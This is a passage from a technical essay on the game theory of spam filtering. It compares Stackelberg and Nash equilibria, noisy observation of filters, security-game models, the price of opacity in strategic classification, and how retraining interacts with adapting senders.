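The learner must occasionally be strict, because otherwise the sender would have no reason to take a "strict" result seriously. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the learner's cost in this equilibrium is $2 + \varepsilon/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, which approaches the leader's cost of 2 as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0. The equilibrium exists for error rates up to one third. In Bagwell's own example, which has slightly different payoffs, Turocy (2016) found in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* that it exists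 as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

In a third equilibrium, the learner is lenient only 1% of the time and has a cost of 3.99. The learner's equilibrium cost in this game can therefore be 2.01, 3.99 or 4, and a modeller needs some reason to expect one of these rather than the others.

Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the Stackelberg outcome. By contrast, *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) found that under noise the simultaneous outcome is stable in all but one of the processes it tried, in which populations of players gradually adopt whatever has been working. In the exception, players continually move towards a best response to what everyone is currently doing. This always leads to the Stackelberg outcome, but Oechssler and Schlag consider the assumptions about what players know somewhat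 unrealistic.

People in a laboratory behaved more like van Damme and Hurkens' players. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had economics students play a game of Bagwell's type for money, against a new opponent each round. The table shows how many student leaders chose the Stackelberg action.

| Error in what the follower is told | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
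| **None, 5 rounds** | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| **1%, 5 rounds** | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| **10%, 5 rounds** | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| **10%, 10 rounds** | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

With 10% noise, most leaders began with the simultaneous action, as Bagwell's argument predicts, but then learned that they didn't need to. Followers mostly took the signal at face value. In the sessions with noise, they answered a "Stackelberg" signal with the other action in only 16 of 212 cases. Bagwell's argument assumes that followers trust their theory of the leader more than the signal they see, which these followers mostly did not do.

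I wouldn't rely heavily on the experiment for conclusions about spam, because each player had two actions, knew the error rate, and learned after every round what the leader had actually done.

Real senders are numerous and may never find out which filter they faced. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) show in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that with several leaders and followers, a particular equilibrium of the noiseless game may not survive small noise. At least one equilibrium outcome always survives, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs.

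Noise has the opposite effect if the follower knows the leader's probabilities and sees the draw imperfectly. In matching pennies, a leader who tosses a fair coin loses every round if the follower sees how it landed. If the follower misreads the coin 10% of the time, the leader wins those rounds and its average loss falls from 1 to 0.8. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024) show that zero-sum games of this kind have an equilibrium whatever form the noise takes.

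### Does repeated probing remove the noise?

A spammer can run more than one test. If each test is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority result of five tests is wrong less than 1% of the time. In the mixed equilibrium, this lowers the learner's cost from 2.125 to about 2.009, so the provider benefits from the spammer's extra tests. Bagwell's argument still applies, because it holds for any error rate above zero.

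A spammer may also have little reason to test at all. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including von Stackelberg's quantity game, a small cost of looking makes the payoffs the same as if the follower couldn't look. The example with one spam message is one such case. Whatever the chance that the sender looks, the learner's expected cost is strictly convex in $w$, so the learner has a single best weight and no reason to randomise. The sender can work out that weight without looking, so he doesn't look, and the learner therefore plays $w = 3$.

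In the game with two filters, a mixed equilibrium again restores the leader's advantage. If looking costs the sender 0.1, the learner can be strict 10% of the time, so that the sender's gain from looking equals its cost. If the sender then looks a third of the time, each filter gives the learner an expected loss of 2. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the value of commitment in contests where the follower can pay for a more precise signal.

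All of this assumes a sender who can calculate what the provider will do. A real one doesn't know the provider's costs, which is presumably why spammers test filters in the first place. Suppose that before testing, the sender's belief about $w$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that each of $n$ tests gives him a reading of $w$ with an independent normal error of variance $\nu^2$. His best estimate is then a weighted average of the readings and his initial guess, with weight

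$$k = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n\sigma^2 + \nu^2}$$

on the readings. His average response is $6 - kw - (1-k)m$, so $k$ does exactly what the probability $p$ of being seen did before. If his initial guess is right, the learner's weight is $6/(2+k)$.

Repeated probing averages the noise away, provided the spammer has some real doubt about the filter. If $\nu^2 = 4\sigma^2$, a single test is quite imprecise, and after it $k$ is 0.2 and the learner's cost is −5.21. After sixteen tests $k$ is 0.8 and the cost is −5.97, so the learner gets almost the full benefit of leading. In Bagwell's case $\sigma^2 = 0$, which means the spammer is certain before he starts, and $k$ stays at zero however often he tests.

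Repeated testing only averages away independent errors, though. If the provider adapts each customer's filter to that customer's mail, the filter on a spammer's test account may differ consistently from everyone else's. A thousand tests would then give him a very precise estimate of that account's filter, but they wouldn't correct for the difference.

### Guards who needn't know whether anyone is watching

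In some games, the leader can choose a strategy without knowing how much the follower sees. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) studied the models behind two American systems, ARMOR, which schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS, which assigns air marshals to flights. In these models, a defender assigns guards to targets at random, and an attacker chooses one target. The standard model assumes that the attacker has watched long enough to know how likely each target is to be guarded, but he may not have watched that long, or the guards may be in plain clothes.

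Suppose one guard protects two targets. An attacker gains 2 from the first target or 1 from the second if the target is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded. If the guard stands at the first target with probability $c$ and at the second otherwise, an attack on the first is worth $2(1-c)$ on average and an attack on the second is worth $c$. The two attacks are worth the same when $c = \tfrac23$.

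A defender that leads wants to guard whichever target it would rather see attacked, as heavily as it can without driving the attacker to the other one. Whichever target that is, the result is $c = \tfrac23$. In the simultaneous game, the attacker has to randomise, because the defender would otherwise always guard his target, and he will randomise only if the targets are equally attractive to him. This also gives $c = \tfrac23$, so the defender can use the same schedule whether or not the attacker has observed it.

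Korzhyk and colleagues prove that every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. Air marshals who have to fly out and back break this condition, because they can't cover the outbound flight alone. In simulations without the condition, the Stackelberg strategy was still nearly always a Nash strategy. The Stackelberg strategy often wasn't a Nash strategy when the attacker could attack several targets at once.

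Spam is closer to that last case, since a spammer attacks every inbox he can reach. The weights 2 and 3 in the one-message example also show that the two strategies can differ for a filter, so a provider can't rely on the guards' result.

Another of their observations does apply here. An attacker needs to know the defender's payoffs to play his part of a Nash equilibrium, but he can respond to a commitment he sees without knowing them.

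### The price of opacity

For published scoring rules, the people who adapt include some whom the learner would like to accept, and hiding the rule can hurt them. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, introduced the "price of opacity" to measure the effect on the learner's accuracy. The learner uses a rule $f$ designed for people who can see it, but keeps it secret. People form an estimate $\hat f$ from the decisions they hear about, for instance those on their friends' loan applications, and adapt to that. If $h(x)$ is the correct decision and $\Delta_f(x)$ stands for a person's features after adapting to $f$, the price of opacity is

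$$\Pr\big[h(x) \ne f(\Delta_{\hat f}(x))\big] - \Pr\big[h(x) \ne f(\Delta_f(x))\big].$$

A small error in $\hat f$ can have a large effect. In the example of the school that counts books, a published threshold of 100 admitted exactly the qualified pupils, those with more than 50 books at home, because parents would buy up to 49 more. Suppose the school instead keeps the threshold secret, and parents conclude from last year's admissions that it is 99. Every family with between 50 and 98 books buys just enough to reach 99, and the school rejects all of their children. The parents' estimate differs from the true rule only for homes with exactly 99 books, but the school now rejects every qualified pupil who started with fewer than 100.

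This happens because people who adapt gather at the boundary, where $f$ and $\hat f$ disagree. Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for everyone whose decision changes when the rule is hidden. They prove that hiding the rule can only turn acceptances into rejections, because anyone who reaches acceptance by aiming at the wrong rule could also have reached it by aiming at the right one.

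Whether the learner's error rate rises depends on who these people are. If the visible rule has an error rate of $e$, it wrongly accepts at most a share $e$ of the population, so hiding it can correct the decisions for at most that share. Everyone else in the enlargement set is newly misclassified. The price of opacity is therefore positive whenever the set contains more than $2e$ of the population. In the school example, $e$ was zero, so any mistake that changed a decision raised the error rate.

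The model probably makes the parents too naive, because they treat their estimate of the threshold as exact. If they had overestimated it by one book, only families with exactly 51 books would have lost out, because they could no longer afford to reach the estimated threshold. Parents who knew they were guessing would buy a few spare books, which is wasteful but much safer. Modelling the applicants as more cautious would therefore give a lower price of opacity.

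Ghalme and colleagues also tested the effect on artificial data and a large set of loan requests, and found that the loss from secrecy can be quite large. Secrecy hurt people with few social connections more than others. People do sometimes pool their data to work out a hidden model. Years before Schufa disclosed its formula, a project called OpenSCHUFA collected data from volunteers to reconstruct it.

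A learner that hides its rule also becomes unable to predict how people will respond. If it knows what they believe, it can plan for their response. A school that learned of the parents' mistake could lower its threshold to 99, and the only pupils it wrongly admitted would then be those with exactly 50 books.

The calculation may well give the opposite result for a spam filter. Most honest senders never adapt to the filter, so the senders who aim for the boundary and just miss it are mainly spammers, and the provider wants to reject them. The exception is the newsletter publisher who tunes his wording, since he is in much the same position as the qualified pupil.

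### When the learner misjudges the sender's costs

Brückner and Scheffer recommend the Stackelberg model when the data generator can be trusted to minimise a cost function. The learner also has to know which one. In the example with one spam message, it assumed that the price of change, $\rho_D$, was 1. With another price, the sender's response is $6 - w/\rho_D$ and the learner's cost becomes

$$-6w + \Big(\frac12 + \frac1{\rho_D}\Big)w^2, \qquad\text{with its minimum at}\quad w = \frac{6\rho_D}{\rho_D + 2}.$$

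The table shows the learner's cost when the sender sees the filter and the true price is half, equal to, or double what the learner assumed.

| Learner's weight | $\rho_D = \tfrac12$ | $\rho_D = 1$ | $\rho_D = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 4.5 | −4.5 | −9 |
| **2** | −2 | −6 | −8 |
| **1.2** | −3.6 | −5.04 | −5.76 |

If changing mail costs the sender half as much as the learner thought, the learner's weight of 2 gives it a cost of −2, whereas a weight of 1.2 would have given −3.6. If changing mail costs the sender twice as much, the learner's cost is −8 when it could have been −9. So underestimating how readily senders change their mail is worse than overestimating it by the same factor. The Nash weight of 3 does particularly badly against a sender who changes his mail easily. It was the safe choice when the learner didn't know what the sender could see, but it doesn't protect against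 misjudging his costs.

A learner that is unsure of the sender's cost of change, $\rho_D$, can use a probability distribution over it. Game theorists call a game with such uncertainty about the players' payoffs a Bayesian game. Suppose $\rho_D$ is equally likely to be $\tfrac12$ or 2. The learner's expected cost is $-6w + 1.75w^2$, so its best weight is about 1.71, with an expected cost of −5.14. Averaging $\rho_D$ first gives 1.25, which leads to a weight of 2.31 and a higher expected cost of −4.53. The sender's response is proportional to $1/\rho_D$, so the lower value of $\rho_D$ matters more than the average suggests.

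The calculation is this simple because there is one message and the sender's response is linear. In a finite game, finding the best mixed strategy for the leader to commit to is NP-hard when the leader faces one of several possible followers. According to Korzhyk and colleagues, the algorithms known at the time could handle only small security games, and no good approximation guarantee is possible unless P = NP.

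In the one-message example, small errors in the learner's estimate of the sender's costs do little harm, because the learner's extra cost grows with the square of the error in $w$. Such errors can do much more harm when the sender has only a few options. In the game with two filters, the learner's best mixture used the strict filter on half of the messages, which gave the learner a cost of 1.5 and left the sender exactly indifferent between keeping and rewriting his template. If the sender's cost of rewriting is even slightly lower than the learner thought, he rewrites and the learner's cost jumps to 4.5.

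The learner can guard against small errors in its estimate of the sender's costs by using the strict filter less often than that estimate allows. If rewriting adds $c$ to the sender's cost, he keeps his template as long as the share of strict filtering is at most $(c-1)/2$. The learner assumed $c = 2$, which puts the limit at 50%. If it uses the strict filter on 40% of messages instead, its loss rises from 1.5 to 1.6, but the sender keeps his template for any $c$ down to 1.8. That seems worthwhile for a provider whose estimate of $c$ could easily be off by a tenth.

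Instead of assuming the senders' costs, the learner can observe how they respond, as in the algorithm by Li and Han. Their convergence proof requires the leader's cost to become insensitive to the follower's action as the leader approaches its own best action. This condition fits cooperation better than conflict. It holds if both players have the same cost function, because the follower has then already minimised the leader's cost too. It fails in the spam example, where at the best weight of 2, each unit the sender takes off the feature still adds 2 to the learner's cost. The algorithm would still find that weight if it observed exact responses, because the sender's response is linear, but the proof doesn't guarantee this when senders have only partly adapted.

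## When the learner retrains

A leader gains from committing first only if it sticks to its action after the follower has responded. An email provider can retrain its filter whenever new mail comes in, and the new mail usually gives it a reason to.

### The temptation to adjust

In the example with one spam message, the learner leads with a weight of 2, the sender lowers his feature from 6 to 4, and the learner's cost is −6. With the feature fixed at 4, a weight of 4 would lower that cost to −8, and ordinary retraining on the latest mail would find that weight. But the sender would then lower the feature to 2, raising the learner's cost to 0.

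The same thing happens with the strict and lenient filters. The learner leads with the lenient filter and has a loss of 2. When it switches to the strict filter, its loss falls to 1 until the senders rewrite their template, then rises to 4. This single update moves the learner from the Stackelberg outcome to the Nash outcome, and further retraining never reverses it because the strict filter is still better than the lenient one against the rewritten template.

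In game theory, a commitment is credible if the follower has reason to believe that the leader will keep it. Patience can make the learner's commitment to the weight of 2 credible. Moving to 4 lowers the learner's daily cost from −6 to −8 until the sender responds, then raises it to 0, so one day after the response cancels the gain from three days before it. If the next release is a month away and senders adapt within five days, the learner's cost would average about −1.3 over the month instead of −6. A provider that can release a new filter every morning does not have this reason to stay at 2.

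### Going round in circles

Suppose the learner retrains on the latest mail each time the sender responds. Its new weight $w_{t+1}$ equals the current feature, $6 - w_t$, so the weight alternates between 2 and 4 forever.

| Event | Weight $w$ | Feature $x'$ | Learner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender has responded to 2** | 2 | 4 | −6 |
| **Learner retrains** | 4 | 4 | −8 |
| **Sender responds** | 4 | 2 | 0 |
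| **Learner retrains** | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| **Sender responds** | 2 | 4 | −6 |

The learner's average cost is −3 when measured after each of the sender's responses, which is worse than the −4.5 of the Nash equilibrium. If all four states last equally long, the average is −4. A learner that retrains as soon as the sender has moved spends nearly all its time in the two states that follow retraining, and it averages −5. Leaving the weight at 2 would have given −6, which is better than any of these averages.

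The cycle depends on the two penalties. With a penalty of strength $\rho_L$ on the weight and a price of change $\rho_D$, the sender responds with $x' = 6 - w/\rho_D$, and the learner's best weight against $x'$ is $x'/\rho_L$. Retraining therefore gives

$$w_{t+1} = \frac{1}{\rho_L}\Big(6 - \frac{w_t}{\rho_D}\Big).$$

This leaves the weight unchanged only at $w^* = 6\rho_D/(\rho_L\rho_D + 1)$. Subtracting $w^*$ from both sides shows what happens to the distance from it:

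$$w_{t+1} - w^* = -\frac{1}{\rho_L\rho_D}\,(w_t - w^*).$$

The weights converge exactly when $\rho_L\rho_D > 1$. At the limit, the weight and the message are best responses to each other, so the limit is the Nash equilibrium. In the original example, $\rho_L\rho_D = 1$, so the weights neither converge nor grow without bound. If the sender's penalty for changing mail is halved, their distance from the equilibrium doubles every round.

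Even when retraining converges, the learner loses the advantage of moving first. With $\rho_L = 1$ and $\rho_D = 2$, the learner's weight as leader is 3 and its cost is −9. Repeated retraining from there changes the weight to 4.5, 3.75, 4.125 and so on towards 4, where the cost rises to −8.

Keeping some older mail in the training set reduces the oscillation. If the learner trains on equal amounts of mail from the last two rounds, the weights go from 2 and 4 to 3, 2.5 and 3.25, and eventually settle at 3. In this example, this relaxes the condition for convergence from $\rho_L\rho_D > 1$ to $\rho_L\rho_D > \tfrac12$. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on data from earlier rounds can converge for a broader class of problems, and observed that it also converged faster. But it converges to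 the same kind of point, so it doesn't restore the leader's advantage.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied retraining in general. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts, as when a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it expects him to default, and the high rate makes default more likely. They describe this influence only by a map $\mathcal D$ that gives, for each model $w$, the distribution $\mathcal D(w)$ of the data after the learner has deployed $w$, so nobody needs to be an adversary.

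A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that it brings about itself:

$$w_{\text{PO}} \in \arg\min_w\; \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(w)}\,\ell(z; w).$$

It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that it has brought about:

$$w_{\text{PS}} \in \arg\min_w\; \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(w_{\text{PS}})}\,\ell(z; w).$$

The variable $w$ appears twice in the first formula and once in the second. Choosing an optimal model means accounting for how the data would change under a different model, whereas a stable model only has to be a fixed point of retraining. Perdomo and colleagues point out that when the data come from people who respond optimally to the model, the optimal model is the leader's Stackelberg action. In that case, the stable model and the response to it form a Nash equilibrium. In the spam example, the optimal and stable weights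 are 2 and 3, respectively.

Their main theorem says when retraining reaches a stable model. It needs three numbers:

- $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move, in earth mover's distance (how much probability has to move, and how far), when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss in the parameters, and it must be positive, which makes the loss strongly convex.
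- $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the spam example, $\varepsilon$ is $1/\rho_D$ and $\gamma$ is $\rho_L$. $\beta$ is 1, because the proof uses it only for changes in the data, and the slope $-x' + \rho_Lw$ changes by one unit per unit of $x'$. The condition is then $1/\rho_D < \rho_L$, as before.

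Dropping any of the assumptions can prevent convergence. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the loss is linear in the parameter, and retraining makes the parameter alternate between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data respond to the model. A filter trained with the hinge loss gets its strong convexity entirely from the penalty on its weights, so the penalty also helps retraining converge.

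In another example, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than $\tfrac12$, and 0 otherwise. Every retrained model is wrong and no stable model exists, although $\tfrac12$ is optimal. A sender who deletes the word "lottery" as soon as its weight passes some threshold produces a similar jump. With many senders whose thresholds differ, the mail as a whole would change more gradually, and the theorem might apply.

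A second theorem shows that stable and optimal models are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. If the weight in the spam example may lie anywhere from 0 to 6, then $L = 6$ and the limit is 12, which is uninformative because two weights in that range can differ by at most 6. With $\rho_D = 10$, the limit drops to 1.2. The actual distance is then 0.45, and the learner's cost is −14.88 at the stable weight and −15 at the optimal one. So when senders find it hard to change their mail, retraining is nearly as good as leading, but the learner also has little to gain from modelling the senders.

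### Retraining a deployed model

The theorem assumes that the learner sees the whole distribution $\mathcal D(w)$ each time it retrains. The finite-sample version requires a number of fresh examples per round that grows exponentially with the number of features. Retraining may well work with far fewer, but the guarantee has no practical use for a filter with thousands of words as features.

The learner also has to wait for people to finish reacting. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the work since 2020, note that the theory does not specify how long this takes. Drivers may settle into new routes within hours of a change in their navigation system, while loan applicants may take years to learn what a bank's model rewards. They therefore consider repeated retraining feasible only if the learner can easily draw samples from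 a simulation. With a good simulation, however, the learner could look for the optimal model directly.

One extension they describe makes the data depend on the previous data as well as the current model. In the simplest version, a fixed share of people react in each round and the rest don't change. This can stop the cycle in the spam example. If half of the senders respond to the weight of 4 by lowering the feature to 2 while the other half stay at 4, the average is 3, and the learner retrains to 3. The best response to that weight is also 3, so if a random half of the senders move there in the next round, the average and the weight stay at 3. The cycle between 2 and 4 continues only if all the senders adapt fully every time.

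A learner can also update its parameters without deploying them, and only deployment changes the data. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares deploying after every new example with deploying only after a batch of updates. Either can be better, depending on how strongly deployment changes the data.

Stability has a practical advantage over optimality, because a provider can check it with the model it has, by retraining on the current mail and seeing whether the weights change. To check optimality, the provider would have to know what mail every other filter would attract. But Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that stable and optimal models can be far apart even when the data respond in simple ways. They also know of no dataset that records how real people's data changed across a series of deployed models. Most experiments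 add an assumed response to a fixed real dataset, so they can show that retraining converges under that assumption, but not that it would converge with real senders.

### The slower player leads

So far the learner has waited for the sender to respond before each update. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order of play depends on which side adapts faster. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by tailoring their mail to it. If the provider retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their mail once a week, today's filter will hardly matter. The spammers do better to anticipate how the provider will respond to their new template, which makes them the leaders.

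They prove that either order can emerge from learning over time if one side is fast enough to reach its best response between the other's moves. The slow learner in their proof tries out slightly altered models, as in the methods for a follower whose costs are unknown, rather than simply retraining on the latest data. A slow learner that kept fitting the latest mail would end up at the Nash weight or in the cycle, so being slow makes leading possible, but the learner must still anticipate the response. Learning the response by trial also takes many updates, because the bound on the learner's average excess loss falls with the fourth root of the number of updates, and halving the bound takes sixteen times as many.

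Zrnic and colleagues also find that both sides can prefer the learner to follow. In one of their models, applicants can freely shift their features by up to a distance $B$ to raise a predicted outcome, and the learner fits a linear regression. Take a single feature with a true coefficient of 1 and $B = 2$. When applicants follow, they always shift the feature by the full 2, so the learner sets the coefficient to only 0.2. Its loss is 0.4 (leaving out unavoidable noise), and the applicants raise their predictions by 0.4. When applicants lead, they know that the learner will lower the coefficient if they inflate the feature more, so they shift it by only 1. The learner then sets the coefficient to 0.5, its loss drops to 0.25 and the applicants' gain rises to 0.5.

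Spammers have the opposite interest, because they want the filter to rely less on the words they use. If the sender in the spam example leads, he knows the learner will answer with $w = x'$, so he minimises $x'^2 + \tfrac12(x'-6)^2$ and lowers the feature to 2. Compared with the game in which the learner leads, the learner's cost rises from −6 to −2 and the sender's from 10 to 12, so both prefer the learner to lead.

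The paper's result for classification, which uses logistic regression, seems to contradict this, because both sides also do at least as well there when the learner follows. But the result includes only the score people gain by changing their features, not the score they started with. In the spam example, this means subtracting $6w$ from the sender's cost. As in the zero-sum version of the example, the extra term matters only to a player who leads.

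| | Weight $w$ | Feature $x'$ | Learner's cost | Sender's cost, whole score | Sender's cost, change in score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner leads** | 2 | 4 | −6 | 10 | −2 |
| **Sender leads, minds the whole score** | 2 | 2 | −2 | 12 | 0 |
| **Sender leads, minds only the change** | 4 | 4 | −8 | 18 | −6 |

A sender who cares only about the change in score prefers to lead, and the learner prefers to follow, as in the paper. But a spam filter blocks or delivers a message according to its whole score, so a spammer is better described as caring about the whole score. An email provider should therefore be wary of concluding that it can give up the lead by retraining as fast as possible. This objection doesn't apply to the regression example, because the original features there average to zero.

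In simulations, both sides again did better when the learner followed, except where the two equilibria coincided. Each run lasted 50,000 rounds, or about 960 years if spammers adapt once a week.

### One game or many

Brückner avoids most of these questions by assumption. He accepts that the learner and data generator keep reacting to each other, but treats the interaction as a series of separate one-shot games in which each player minimises only that round's cost. The players may learn from earlier rounds, but neither accepts a loss now to gain an advantage later.

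His reasons come from the applications. Spammers typically rent a botnet for a batch of mail and want each campaign to make a profit. A card fraudster who plans beyond the current round is more likely to be caught in that round. A provider can't accept poor filtering now for the chance of better filtering later. He adds that a repeated game is hard to solve, and that testing the solution would require a real opponent for several rounds.

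The spam example shows what the assumption rules out. Suppose the sender always writes for the last filter he saw, and the learner alternates between weights of 0 and 6, switching just after he sends his mail. After seeing a weight of 0, the sender leaves his message unchanged, and the weight of 6 catches it, giving the learner a cost of −18. After seeing 6, he lowers the feature to 0, and the learner, back at a weight of 0, has a cost of 0. The learner averages −9, below the −6 it gets by leading. But it has to switch its filter off every other round, which Brückner thinks no provider would do. The strategy would also stop working once the sender noticed the pattern.

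His reasons are more convincing for the spammer than for the provider. Someone who rents a botnet for a week may not care about next month, but the provider will still be filtering mail next year, and it can give up a small gain now if that keeps senders from rewriting their templates. The weight of 2 is a mild example of this. If each round is a one-shot game and the learner can still adjust after the sender has moved, the learner will change the weight to 4. The Stackelberg model therefore needs something outside the single round, such as a release schedule, to hold the learner to its choice.

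A learner that treats the rounds as separate also has to be careful with its data. Brückner expects that mail from one round may become training data for the next. That mail already contains the senders' response to the last filter, so a learner that takes it for unaltered mail will allow for the response twice. In the example, the learner would see the feature at 4, take that as the starting point and lower its weight from 2 to 1.33. If the sender still measures his changes from the original 6, repeated retraining leads to a weight of 1.5 and a cost of −5.63 instead of −6. The difference is small here, and the learner can avoid it by using a sample of mail from before the senders adapted, if it has one.
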